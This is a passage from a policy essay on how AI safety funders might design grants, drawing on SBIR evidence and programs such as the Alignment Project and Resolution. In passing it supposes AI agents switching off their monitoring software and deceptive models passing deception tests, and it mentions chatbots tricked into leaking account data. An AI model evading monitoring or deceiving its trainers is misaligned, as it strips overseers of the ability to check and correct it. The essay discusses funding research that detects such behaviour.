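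Two other findings support this explanation. About half of the winners' later defense contracts came from outside the Air Force, so firms were finding customers that the officials who wrote the call didn't represent. The advantage of an open award was also larger among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry, where the Air Force was least likely to know what firms could offer.

This explanation also means that much of the research already existed. The Air Force encouraged firms to adapt things they were developing for private customers, and the open award paid for a report on how the military could use them. That may be a very good purchase, but the report adds little research. The rise in patents suggests that some new invention followed. However, Howell and colleagues found that winners were more likely than losers to end up with a patent even though they did not file more applications,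 which suggests better inventions rather than more of them.

Congress liked the results enough that in 2022 it required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year.

### What carries over to AI safety

The best argument for open calls in AI safety is that nobody knows which approaches will work, including the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains a $7.5 million gift to outside researchers partly on the grounds that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable." A topic that names a method today would probably name a popular one. An open call could also reach people no grantmaker would think to ask. For example, a cryptographer might notice that checking the work of a more capable AI system resembles a problem her field has studied for decades.

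However, most alignment research has no prospective buyer. An Air Force winner could tell investors about a future customer, while a researcher who finds a better way to detect deception will usually publish it and hope that AI developers use it. The Energy Department's topics are much broader than the Air Force's specified ones (a single topic covers geothermal energy, for example), and its Phase I grants had large effects even though the department didn't plan to buy the results. This suggests that a large government buyer isn't essential, but those firms could still hope to sell to private customers. The evidence therefore applies better to a startup selling evaluation tools than to a mathematician working on alignment theory. A funder can become the buyer by promising to purchase the work, as discussed in "Grants, purchase contracts and ownership of results."

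An open call also makes it easier for researchers to get paid for work they already planned to do. They can submit next year's plan with a new introduction, whereas a specified topic at least requires them to work on something the funder chose. Funding planned work was almost the purpose of the Air Force program, because the Air Force wanted access to technology that private investors were already funding. But a safety foundation wants to fund research that wouldn't happen otherwise.

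Another danger in funding AI safety research is that a project can mainly make AI systems more capable. A better training method may make models both more reliable and more powerful, and applicants will stress the reliability. The funder can think this through once for a specified topic, before publishing the call, but in an open call reviewers have to consider it for every proposal.

Finally, some of the tools that AI safety needs are easy to describe. A foundation that wants a public test of whether AI agents will switch off their monitoring software can describe the simulated workplace, the scoring and the license in two pages. The Air Force evidence against specified topics matters less here. Specified awards failed partly because they did not lead to the further contracts the Air Force needed before it could use anything, but AI developers can run a free test as soon as someone publishes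 it.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is mostly an open call, although it lists priorities. It opened on July 30, 2025, with £15 million from government bodies, foundations and companies, including Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the project aims to find ways to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and to design systems that don't try.

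*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) lists eleven priority areas. Several are academic fields, such as cryptography, computational complexity, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Others are closer to the daily work of AI labs, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), benchmark design and AI control. Hilton says UK AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated, a sensible way to avoid paying for research that others would fund. Applicants could also propose something outside the list.

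Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and the coalition would consider larger requests. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also invited people who were "just beginning to explore" alignment. But *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) said career changers were less likely to be approved without evidence of having delivered work in the field. An independent researcher could apply but might need a host organization, and a doctoral student could lead a project only if the university employed the student. Companies might receive equity investment instead of a grant.

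Applicants began with a short form that had room for 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged it on five criteria, and an application had to pass all of them:

- whether the project was relevant to the program's goals
- whether it was feasible
- whether it was original
- whether anyone could act on the results
- whether the team and budget were likely to deliver

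None of these criteria covers whether the research would happen without the grant. Applicants had to explain why they needed the money, but only as part of the 200 words on the budget. UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project, explicitly called for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding," according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Any applicant can claim that, so the funder still has to check it.

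UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The reviewers shortlisted 101 applications for the second stage, about one in eight, and funded 60, about one in thirteen.

UK AISI gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor," a staff member who spent several weeks helping to improve the proposal. Sponsors did not sit on the final panel because UK AISI thought they might favor the projects they had worked on. Sponsors do part of what the interested Air Force office did for open winners, since applicants from outside the field can talk to someone who knows what alignment researchers could use. But a sponsor can't promise that any AI developer will adopt the result.

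Splitting the process into two stages also saved a lot of reviewing time. If a first reading takes two hours and a full review takes twenty, reading 800 short forms and reviewing 101 full proposals would take about 3,600 hours, or two years of one person's work. Reviewing all 800 in full would take about nine years. Few safety funders have enough staff even for the two-stage process. The Air Force's open topics had only about two proposals per award, compared with thirteen here.

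The budget grew from £15 million to £27 million during the selection, as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. That came to about £450,000 per project, and at that average the original budget would have funded only about 33 projects. OpenAI's £5.6 million gift was enough for 12. OpenAI says it used the existing selection process rather than setting up its own. This is an easy way for a company or foundation with few grantmakers to support more research, although some of those 12 projects might have received funding elsewhere.

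UK AISI describes three of the winners, and they show both the strengths and weaknesses of an open call. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of how rules and information shape behavior to study how to control AI systems. The grant mainly changes what they work on, which is what a funder would hope an open call does, since neither would have answered a request for a piece of software.

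LawZero is a nonprofit building an AI system designed to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, so it could probably find other funders. Bengio is also on the project's advisory board, and UK AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account.

The physicist Eva Silverstein and her Stanford colleague Surya Ganguli are working on a training method with more predictable results, which might make it easier to steer a model toward safe behavior. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which AI companies want and some would pay for. The project may still be worth funding for the predictability alone, but a funder could reasonably pay only for the steering experiments.

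An open call that runs once will miss most of the ideas people have afterward. The Air Force held three rounds a year, so a firm with a new idea never had to wait long. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer of 2026. UK AISI's later *The Alignment Project* says a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expects to run other academic grants.

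### A more open call and a narrower one

Thinking Machines offers credits for research on downloadable, or open-weight, models and gives applicants more choice of topic. It suggests several directions, such as safeguards that survive further training and estimates of the worst harm a released model could do, and says the list is "non-exhaustive on purpose." But it also invites people already working on a safety project that more credits could speed up. This comes close to asking for work that would happen anyway, only more slowly. It may not matter much, since the grants are small and credits cost the company less than cash.

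In one suggested project, researchers would train a model on defensive computer-security skills, then measure how much it had improved at both defense and attack. A funder worried about making AI more capable could ask every applicant for a similar comparison, with separate measurements of the safety benefit and general capability.

Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call is also broad but offers much more money. It covers research on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI systems, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a listing for applicants. Projects last one to three years and can receive up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other.

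Safeguarded AI is a much narrower program run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that backs risky research and also contributes to the Alignment Project. The program has £59 million for one approach, proving mathematically that an AI system will behave safely in a precise model of its surroundings. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the theory teams' intended output as a single dissertation-length document defining the languages in which others will write these models and proofs. In 2026 the program was also accepting applications for work on cybersecurity.

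| Call | What applicants can propose | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Any safety research on open-weight models | Up to $50,000 in credits |
| Schmidt Sciences | Research on understanding, predicting or controlling risks from advanced AI | From under $1 million to over $5 million |
| Alignment Project | Eleven priority areas, or anything else that serves its two goals | £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes more |
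| Safeguarded AI | Parts of one mathematical approach, with named outputs | £59 million for the whole program |

ARIA is taking a bigger risk than the other funders. If developers can't describe the real world precisely enough for the proofs to mean anything, most of the £59 million will have paid for good mathematics that does little for safety. But ARIA had sound reasons to be specific. Computers can check whether a proof is valid, and other teams in the program need the languages for their own work. ARIA also left the method open, funding more than 15 theory teams with quite different mathematical ideas, so its call is much less restrictive than one for a replacement for silver paint.

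### When to name the product

A funder should specify the product if it knows who will use it and can write down, before reading any proposals, how it will decide whether the finished work is good enough. Otherwise it should describe the problem, say what evidence would count as progress, and let applicants choose the method.

The test of whether agents switch off their monitoring software meets both conditions. The funder can require that the test run on any model and that its scores agree with those of human judges in a sample of cases. The funder can also ask UK AISI or a developer to commit to running it. It should still ask developers whether they plan to build and publish such a test themselves.

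A method for training models not to deceive people fails the first condition, because a deceptive model might pass whatever test the funder wrote. Paying for a method that passes could therefore reward one that makes models better at hiding deception. For this research, the funder should run an open call, ask applicants what they would do without the money, and have reviewers consider how useful the method would be to someone who only wanted a more powerful model. The call can still be limited to deception, much as an Energy Department topic covers a whole technology but leaves applicants to decide what to build.

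If a funder can't tell which case it is in, the Air Force results are a reason to leave the call open, provided it has people to read the proposals. It can then use the proposals to write better specified topics. For example, if ten unrelated applicants all budget for building the same simulated workplace, the funder can pay one team to build it for everyone. Howell and colleagues similarly recommend that agencies ask firms for information before deciding what to buy.

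## Award size, stages and matching money

A funder with $10 million can make ten grants of $1 million, or make 40 small grants and save the rest for the projects that go well. The cutoff comparisons give some support to both plans. The Energy Department's $150,000 first grants and the EU's €1.6 million grants both helped the winning firms a lot, but the EU's €50,000 grants did not.

### How large a first award needs to be

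Santoleri and colleagues attribute the poor results of the €50,000 European grants to their small size and their focus on early proof-of-concept work, far from any market. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because the Air Force's open awards were also about $50,000 and they worked. The Energy Department's successful Phase I grants also paid for proof of concept, so the stage of the work can't be the whole explanation either.

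A small award probably works when it pays for what the next funder needs to see. Energy investors needed to see a prototype. A military office needed to see a use for an existing product, and $50,000 paid for finding one. The small European grants paid for business plans, which few investors were looking for.

The European rules also affected who applied. A firm could apply directly for the large grant, but it could not have two proposals or projects in the program at once, so taking the small grant meant postponing the large one. Firms ready for €1.6 million had good reason to skip the €50,000. The small grants may therefore have gone mostly to projects that were far from attracting outside funding.

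A safety funder can set the size of a first award by asking who would pay for the next step and what would persuade them. Suppose a larger foundation will consider a new method for detecting deception only after seeing it work on a real model. If that test takes six months of a researcher's time at $200,000 a year, plus $50,000 of computing, it would cost $150,000. A $50,000 grant would pay for three months and no computing, so the researcher could improve the plan but not run the test. But $50,000 might be plenty for a mathematician who only needs time to finish a proof.

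### When stages are worth having

Suppose one project in five will succeed, and reviewers can't tell which from the applications. Ten grants of $1 million would then produce two successes on average. The alternative is to spend $4 million on 40 first grants of $100,000, and the other $6 million on six large grants for projects that pass the first stage. These invented numbers show how much depends on what the first stage reveals:

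| How well the first stage sorts the projects | Successes among the six large grants |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 6 |
| Passes three-quarters of the good projects and a quarter of the bad | 2.6 |
| Not at all | 1.2 |

In the last row, the funder spends $4 million, learns nothing, and would have done better with ten large grants. A first stage therefore suits work that produces a fairly clear result in a few months, such as building a prototype of an evaluation tool. The Energy Department's grants seem to have funded this kind of work, since Howell found that more than half of the gain in venture funding came within a year of the award. Alignment theory often produces no visible results in its first six months, so a funder who believes in a theorist should probably pay for two or three years at once.

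Funding in stages also takes more staff time. In the middle row, instead of making ten awards, the funder makes 40 and then reviews requests from the 14 projects that pass the first stage. That is a serious burden in a field short of grantmakers, and the biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, is moving toward larger grants. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it has made most of its largest grants this year, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

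Within a stage, a funder can pay everything at the start or in installments. The Energy Department paid Phase I as a lump sum and did not monitor how firms spent it, though a firm had to show progress before applying for Phase II. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The project will consider one payment in advance only in exceptional cases.

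Paying in arrears protects public money, but it is hardest on the applicants a grant would help most. A £450,000 project lasting a year costs £37,500 a month. If reimbursement arrives a month after each monthly report, the team needs about £75,000 of its own. A university can cover that easily, but a new nonprofit may have nothing in the bank. Paying each quarter in advance, and stopping if a report doesn't arrive, would put at most three months' money at risk.

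### A second stage that good projects will apply for

More than a third of the Energy Department's Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and they included many of the firms that investors liked best. The rules kept some of them from applying.

Under the ownership rule, a firm could become ineligible by raising the private money that Phase I had helped it attract. The National Research Council's *Venture Funding and the NIH SBIR Program* (2009) points out that investors can together take control of a firm in its first venture round, even if each holds only a minority share.

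A startup in that position may not need a grant for its main product but may need $300,000 to release a free version of its test. A safety funder should let such a company apply, but should pay only for work the company would not do otherwise.

Other firms had changed their plans or found that their idea didn't work. The department learned about a firm's commercial progress only if the firm applied for Phase II, so it knew least about the firms that left. A funder should ask every grantee for a short final report, whether or not the grantee wants more money. In the second application, the funder should ask what the team has learned and what it would do now. The team should have to keep working on the same problem but be free to change its method, since a team that shows its own method fails has often done useful work and may know best what to try next.

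Plans go out of date especially fast in AI. Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, says the best AI systems have only recently become able to make real progress on theory. A team that planned in January to spend a year on a proof might have an AI system by June that can do much of the work, and a sensible funder would let the team move on to the next problem.

Phase I covered about nine months of work, and Phase II arrived in two payments of $500,000, roughly two and three years after the first award. A firm that spent its Phase I money on schedule would then go about 15 months without anything from the department. A team of four that costs $80,000 a month would need $1.2 million to cover that gap. A firm without investors may have to let people go, while a firm with investors can cover the gap but needs the grant less.

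A safety funder could avoid most of the gap between first and second grants by taking second applications in the fourth month of a six-month grant. If the decision is late, the funder could keep paying salaries until it decides.

Fixing these rules might make large second grants look better than they did at the Energy Department. Toole and Czarnitzki (2005), in *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that biomedical firms that completed Phase II were more likely to get venture capital afterward. That may reflect which firms the reviewers chose, and the study did not compare firms on either side of an award cutoff. Still, medical products need years of costly testing, so a second grant may fund a firm until investors can judge it.

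### The Resolution grant

The largest staged grant in AI safety does not require a second application. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution in July, a month after the nonprofit was founded. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, and its founders include people who ran the Alignment Project.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much computing power its research needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution can raise money elsewhere and says it intends to. It can also change direction, because it is working on several theoretical and experimental ideas and says that all of them could fail. The grant therefore avoids the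 problems that kept firms away from Phase II.

Both conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, not whether its research works. That makes sense for alignment theory, where a year of good work may produce nothing an outsider can score. The conditions also keep $52 million from sitting unused if Resolution can't find enough researchers. But Coefficient has committed two-thirds of the money before seeing any results.

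Tying money to hiring also gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly in a field with few experienced people. It says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms," though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. Recruits from other safety groups would add little research overall, so Coefficient could count only people from outside the field toward the condition.

At about $1.3 to the pound, $160 million is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million budget, which paid for 60 projects. SBIR's record favors spreading money over many first awards, but it doesn't settle whether alignment funders should do the same. The Energy Department's winners could look for investors once their prototypes worked, while 60 small alignment projects will have to go back to the same few funders at about the same time. One large organization can also keep a team together and give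 it far more computing power than a one-year grant would buy. But if Coefficient is wrong about Resolution's leaders, it has made a very expensive mistake, whereas 60 smaller grants would probably not all fail together.

### What a match shows

A matching requirement means the recipient must raise a set amount from others to receive the award. SBIR has normally had no such requirement, but the law that renewed it in April 2026 created Strategic Breakthrough Awards of up to $30 million, which firms must match dollar for dollar. The awards are meant to help firms cross the "Valley of Death" between a Phase II prototype and a product in use, as the law firm Wiley explains in *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026). The Air Force was already making larger awards to Phase II firms that brought matching money from investors or other military offices.

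The bill in the Congressional Record (2026) allows these awards only to firms that have already won a Phase II. Agencies can pay in installments as a firm reaches milestones, over no more than four years, and must finalize the contract within 90 days of receiving a proposal. An agency can spend up to 0.5% of its outside research budget on these awards, which is nearly a sixth of its SBIR money, since SBIR gets 3.2% of that budget. The Congressional Research Service instead describes the limit as 0.5% of SBIR funds, which would be far less. One $30 million award costs as much as about 140 average Phase I awards.

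A match looks like good evidence that a project deserves support, because somebody else has put money into it. It is much worse evidence that the award adds research. Suppose a company wins $10 million and matches it with $10 million from investors:

| What investors would have paid without the award | Spending with award and match | Research added |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
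| $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $0 |

The funder sees the same thing in all three cases, and the company meets the requirement in full each time.

Congress tried to exclude private money that would have come anyway by requiring that it be new and come "as a result of an award." But the company and its investors both gain by saying that the award led to the investment, and an investor who has already decided to put in $10 million can easily wait to sign until the award arrives. A funder would learn more by asking to see the offer the investors would make without the award.

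The matching rule also shuts out firms that have trouble raising money. Goodwin's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act Will Bring Big Changes* (2026) notes that the $30 million awards will go only to firms that can show "immediate commercial traction." Those firms are among the most likely to find the money anyway. The law lets agencies favor technologies that private investors neglect, but firms developing them will have the hardest time raising a match. They can use other federal money instead, but then the match isn't evidence of private investors' interest.

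The Defense Department more usefully requires at least 20% of the match to be new Defense money from outside the first two SBIR phases. Some part of the military therefore has to give up money it could have spent on something else, which is good evidence that it wants the product.

A smaller match does less damage. The EU's large grants covered 70% of a project's costs, so firms had to find about 43 cents for every euro of grant, or roughly €690,000 for the average grant. The grants still had large effects, even for young and small firms. The EU could cover all the costs of health research projects, so firms in that field didn't need a match.

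A funder could also pay for the prototype without a match, then require one for the large award that follows. The Energy Department's winners raised private money after they had built something, and many could not have raised it before.

Some US states add their own money to the federal awards of local firms. The economists Lauren Lanahan and Maryann Feldman have studied these top-ups in Kentucky and North Carolina. Because the firms don't have to persuade anyone else to get the extra money, comparing them with similar winners in states without a top-up can show what a larger award does. A foundation could top up Alignment Project grants in the same way without having to choose the projects itself, provided the extra money paid for extra research. If the original budget already covered the project, a top-up might do little more than raise salaries.

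### A match for research with no investors

Most alignment research will never earn a profit, so requiring private capital would exclude nearly all of it. The research that still qualified would be closest to what AI companies already want. If a mathematician working on alignment theory fails to attract investors, that shows nothing about the quality of the work.

A funder could instead count money from other charities as matching money. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI attracted over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This shows that an organization can demonstrate outside support without investors. But a few large funders know the same researchers and read the same proposals, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than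 agreement among unconnected funders.

A match may also add little money to the field. A $1 million match adds only $100,000 if it comes from a safety foundation that would have spent 90 cents of each dollar on comparable work anyway, but $900,000 if it comes from a university that would have spent 10 cents. A match from inside the field also takes up the time of another foundation's grantmakers, who are scarce. So a safety funder should ask for a match from outside the field or not ask for one.

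For evaluation tools, a commitment of staff time may be better than cash. If an AI developer agrees to assign an engineer for a month to run a new test, somebody there presumably expects to use it. But the funder shouldn't require this for every test, because a developer might refuse to help with one that would embarrass it.

### What applying and waiting cost

An application that takes one or two people two months costs $11,000 to $21,000 at the Energy Department applicants' average wage of about $64,000 a year. With about 6.5 applicants for each award, applicants could together spend $70,000 to $140,000 competing for each $150,000 grant. This is a high estimate, since some applications take less time and some of the planning is useful anyway.

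An average applicant had about a 15% chance of winning $150,000, an expected value of about $23,000, which barely exceeded the cost of applying. This helps explain why the prospect of a Phase II grant was, as an Energy Department official told Howell, a strong reason for firms to apply for Phase I. A funder that offers a small first grant with no chance of a larger one should therefore keep the application very short.

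The Alignment Project's two-step process saved its applicants a lot of work, which matters in a field that is short of researchers. If the short form takes two days and a full proposal takes one person four weeks, the 800 applicants and 101 finalists spent about 60 working days for each of the 60 awards. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent about 270 days per award.

The process was still slow. UK AISI planned to tell applicants the results between November 5 and 19, 2025. It announced the first awards in February 2026, 205 days after the launch, though some winners may have heard earlier.

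SBIR applicants had a similar wait when the program's authority lapsed for 195 days. Agencies can carry unspent fiscal 2026 money into fiscal 2027, according to Fox Rothschild's *SBIR/STTR Program Reauthorized Through 2031* (2026). So some of the money will arrive late instead of being lost, but small firms still have to meet payroll while they wait.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast AI is moving. Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. If he is right, 205 days is about a fifth to just over a quarter of the time left. Suppose a safety method is useful only if developers adopt it within 30 months, and it takes a year to develop. A six-week funding decision leaves more than 16 months for adoption, while a 205-day decision leaves about 11. If superintelligence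 arrives a decade later than Irving expects, the delay matters much less, although a proposal about today's models will still be out of date when the money arrives.

A large funder can act quickly. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

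A funder can decide on a Fields Medal winner in 12 days more easily than on a stranger, so a funder in a hurry will tend to choose people it already knows, who are also the most likely to have other offers. Stages can help because a funder can give an unknown applicant $150,000 quickly and leave the slower vetting for the larger grant. Howell's evidence supports spending less time on the first decision, since the Energy Department's rankings of strong applicants hardly predicted which would succeed. A funder still has to read the applications to remove the weak ones, but spending another month ranking the rest is probably a waste of time.

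## Grants, purchase contracts and ownership of results

A funder can pay for research by giving a grant, ordering a finished product, offering a prize for a result, or buying shares in the company doing the work. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone will buy what the research produces. Hardly anyone will buy a theorem about alignment, but evaluation tools have a market, and customers or investors may already be willing to pay for the tool a startup describes in its grant application.

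### Who buys evaluation tools

AI developers test their models before release and hire outsiders for some of the work. Companies that use AI also pay for testing. A bank with a customer-service chatbot, for example, will pay for software that checks whether a stranger can trick the chatbot into revealing account details. Government institutes such as UK AISI run their own tests and need tools for them. Auditors will need tools too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

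Investors and larger companies have put a lot of money into this market. Irregular, which tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million. That month, two established security companies also announced that they were buying startups that protect AI applications. Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose free software many programmers use to test AI applications.

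These deals make it more likely that a grant for something customers want would only replace investors' money. Illinois's audit requirement adds to this likelihood even before it takes effect, because a company developing audit software in 2026 can show investors a law that will create customers in 2028.

Customers mostly pay to learn about their own systems. A bank wants to know whether its chatbot leaks data, but has little reason to pay for a test of whether next year's models will deceive the people training them. Such a test is a measurement tool, and Myers and colleagues argue that the private sector undersupplies measurement tools in general because they produce information, which is hard to charge for. SBIR has paid for several, including a Picometrix device for inspecting the seams between panels on the F-35 fighter and a method of inspecting bridges without stopping traffic.

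The audit market will have the same gap. An auditor will buy software that makes audits cheaper, but it has less reason to pay for research into whether the tests are valid, because its clients want to pass. A law can require a company to buy an audit, but the company can look for the easiest one unless regulators also set a standard for the tests.

The funder can ask a startup who would pay for the tool and how much. If the startup can name the customers, the funder can let them pay for it. If many people would use the tool but no one would pay for it, it is a good candidate for public or charitable money.

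### What a promise to buy adds

A funder can also create a customer. In Belenzon and Cioaca's study of federal contracts, the hope of a later order drew in private research spending. A federal grant usually pays in advance and asks only for a company's best effort, while a federal research contract sets milestones and requires the company to deliver something. An agency may use a contract only when the main purpose of the deal is to acquire a product or service. The company that does the research well often gets the order for the finished product without competing for it. Among the publicly traded companies in the study, the average contractor received $18 million a year in research contracts and $93 million in the orders that come after research.

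The prospect of an order can be worth more to a company than the research money. In April 2021, NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a Moon lander, under a $2.9 billion contract. Three months later its rival Blue Origin offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs if NASA let it stay in the competition. NASA did not accept the offer, although it later announced a second competition.

Belenzon and Cioaca estimate that each extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend another $4.7 million of its own on research. Because a promising technology can attract both contracts and company spending, they predicted each company's contracts from changes outside its control, such as unexpected increases in an agency's budget. They also separately studied how companies responded when the Cold War ended. The extra contracts raised the number of scientific papers by company researchers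 by 3% and the number of renowned scientists on staff by 10%, but did not change the number of patents. The companies seem to have spent the money on early scientific work, which is hard to profit from without a government order.

The effect has weakened over time. Reforms in the 1980s and 1990s opened more of the later orders to competition, so doing the research gave a company less of an advantage in winning them. Over the same period, agencies withdrew more money from contracts they had already signed, which Belenzon and Cioaca read as a sign of failed projects. The published version of their study, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), adds that the extra research came mostly from large companies that could also manufacture the product.

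Wallsten's study, which found displacement, also covered publicly traded companies. Contracts had the opposite effect, perhaps because companies expected a large order, though his sample was small and the two studies cover different periods. Both results apply better to an established developer than to a small startup.

A safety funder can roughly estimate how much private money an order would attract. Suppose a foundation pays two companies to build prototypes of an evaluation tool and promises $5 million in purchases to whichever does better. If a company expects to keep a fifth of that as profit, winning is worth $1 million. Each starts with an even chance and thinks spending more on research would raise its chance to 70%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth $200,000, so that is the most it would add. If both companies do this, their chances stay even, but the research gets done.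 With a $1 million order, each would add at most $40,000. A promise to buy one copy of a test would probably attract little private research.

Few foundations can place large orders alone, but several could place one jointly with a government institute and an audit firm. They would have to agree in advance on the price, the deadline, what the tool must do and who decides whether it does. Companies will also want to see the money set aside, since a promise that depends on next year's budget is worth less. Safety funders currently offer something weaker. UK AISI, for example, tells applicants to its Challenge Fund that their research could help it test real AI models, which gives them a likely user but no order.

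A guaranteed order can leave the buyer dependent on one supplier. In Phase III of SBIR, an agency may buy from an award winner without holding a competition, and the government may not disclose the winner's technical data to competitors. These terms protect a small company from competitors copying its product at lower cost. A funder that wants everyone to use an AI safety test can't offer this protection, so it has to offer a higher price.

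### Tax credits for startup investors

A government could instead subsidize investors and let them choose the companies. More than 14 countries and most US states give tax credits to "angel" investors, individuals who put their own money into startups. According to NBER, Matthew Denes, Howell and three colleagues found that the US credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18% and the number of angel investors by 32%. But the credits did not lead to more new high-tech firms or more jobs.

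Part of the apparent increase was relabeling. Company insiders and founders' relatives often invest in a young firm anyway, and the credit gave them a reason to call themselves angel investors. The rest of the money went largely to firms that grew slowly.

Professional investors hardly responded to the tax credit because it matters less to them than a startup's chance of a very large return. Suppose someone invests $100,000 in a startup that might return a hundred times the money. The expected return is $200,000 if the chance of success is 2% and $100,000 if it is 1%. A one-point difference in the investor's estimate therefore changes the expected return by $100,000, while a 30% tax credit is worth $30,000. One investor told the economists, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." The credit matters much more to someone putting $100,000 into a relative's firm that will at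 best return $110,000.

Tax credits for investors would be a poor way to fund AI safety research. The testing startups with the best prospects already have investors, and a credit would do nothing for a test that its makers plan to give away. A foundation that offered to cover part of investors' losses would probably get similar results, because that offer, like the credit, matters most to people backing companies with modest prospects.

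### Comparing grants, contracts, prizes and equity

Myers and colleagues use economic theory to match kinds of research to kinds of organization, based on how precisely the funder can describe what it wants, how much the work will cost, and how risky it is. If the funder can describe the result precisely, a business should do the work, and a small business is best when the project is cheap and risky. If it can't describe the result, cheap and risky work suits universities and philanthropy, while costly but safer work suits national laboratories. These are predictions from theory, but they help a funder choose how to pay as well as whom to pay.

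| Way of paying | What it can add | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Work that nobody would buy, by people who need money before they start | Pays for work already planned, or produces something no one uses |
| Purchase contract | Research the company pays for itself to win the order | The product meets the written requirements but is no use, or small teams can't afford to wait for payment |
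| Prize | Attempts by people the funder has never heard of | Teams without savings can't enter, and several may do the same work |
| Equity | Cash for a company that may one day repay it | Replaces other investors' money, and gives the funder a stake in the company's sales |

A prize costs the funder nothing if everyone fails. Suppose five equally good teams compete for $1 million. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so each might spend up to $200,000, and together they do up to $1 million of research. But a team with no money can't enter, and if four teams repeat the winner's work, the field gains much less than $1 million of useful research. A prize also pays a company in full for work it had already planned to do.

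Prizes work best when anyone can check the result and attempts take few resources. For example, a funder could pay people who find a way for a deceptive model to pass a test for deception. Their findings could also improve tests that other grants have funded. A prize for a proof is riskier than it used to be, because an AI system might find the proof for a few hundred dollars. The funder should try using one before offering $1 million.

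A funder that displaces other investors' money loses less if it buys shares than if it makes a grant. If a foundation buys $1 million of shares that another investor would have bought, it adds no research, but it owns shares worth about $1 million, whereas it would not get a grant back. The shares are most likely to lose their value when the company had no other investors, which is also when the foundation's money adds the most research. A foundation that judges its fund by financial returns will therefore tend to buy shares in companies that didn't need its money.

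Israel's Yozma program matched private money in ten venture funds at a rate of 40%, up to $8 million per fund, and let the funds choose companies with few restrictions. This can help build an investment industry, but investors will choose the products that pay them best. In Myers and colleagues' data, venture-backed firms had higher revenue and more employees than SBIR-backed ones, while SBIR-backed firms won nearly eight times as much in federal contracts and produced about three times as many patents. Some of this difference comes from which firms sought which kind of money, but the source of money may also affect a company's work. A safety funder that wants public tests shouldn't expect to get them by giving its money to venture capitalists.

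### How much of the benefit went to others

The case for paying for work that no one will buy depends on the size of the spillovers. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) estimates that other inventors produce three patents for every one by an Energy Department grant winner. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes an earlier version of the study in detail, including how it reached an estimate of this kind.

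They had to link each grant to patents by people who never received a grant. Patent citations would have missed many of these links, so they compared the wording of grant topics and patents. The patent system sorts inventions into more than 10,000 narrow classes. If a grant topic used many words distinctive of the patents in one class, they counted the topic's grants as an investment in that class. They could then test whether more money in a class led to more patents by anyone.

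The department might have funded technologies that were about to take off anyway. Myers and Lanahan addressed this by using the states' automatic top-ups to federal awards. Two classes could receive the same federal money but different totals because the winners in one class happened to be in a state with a top-up. The states weren't choosing technologies, so the extra money was effectively a windfall.

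The results below are based on these windfalls and depend heavily on how closely a patent had to match the grant's topic for Myers and Lanahan to count it.

| Required match | Grant money per patent by winners | Grant money per patent by anyone in the US | Others' patents for each winner's patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | $3.52 million | $2.31 million | 0.5 |
| Medium | $1.27 million | $0.45 million | 1.8 |
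| Loose | $1.05 million | $0.30 million | 2.5 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. With the medium match, $1.27 million produces one patent by the winners. At $0.45 million per patent, the same money produces 2.8 patents nationwide, so other inventors account for 1.8. In the published study, about 60% of the three extra patents, also 1.8, occur within the United States.
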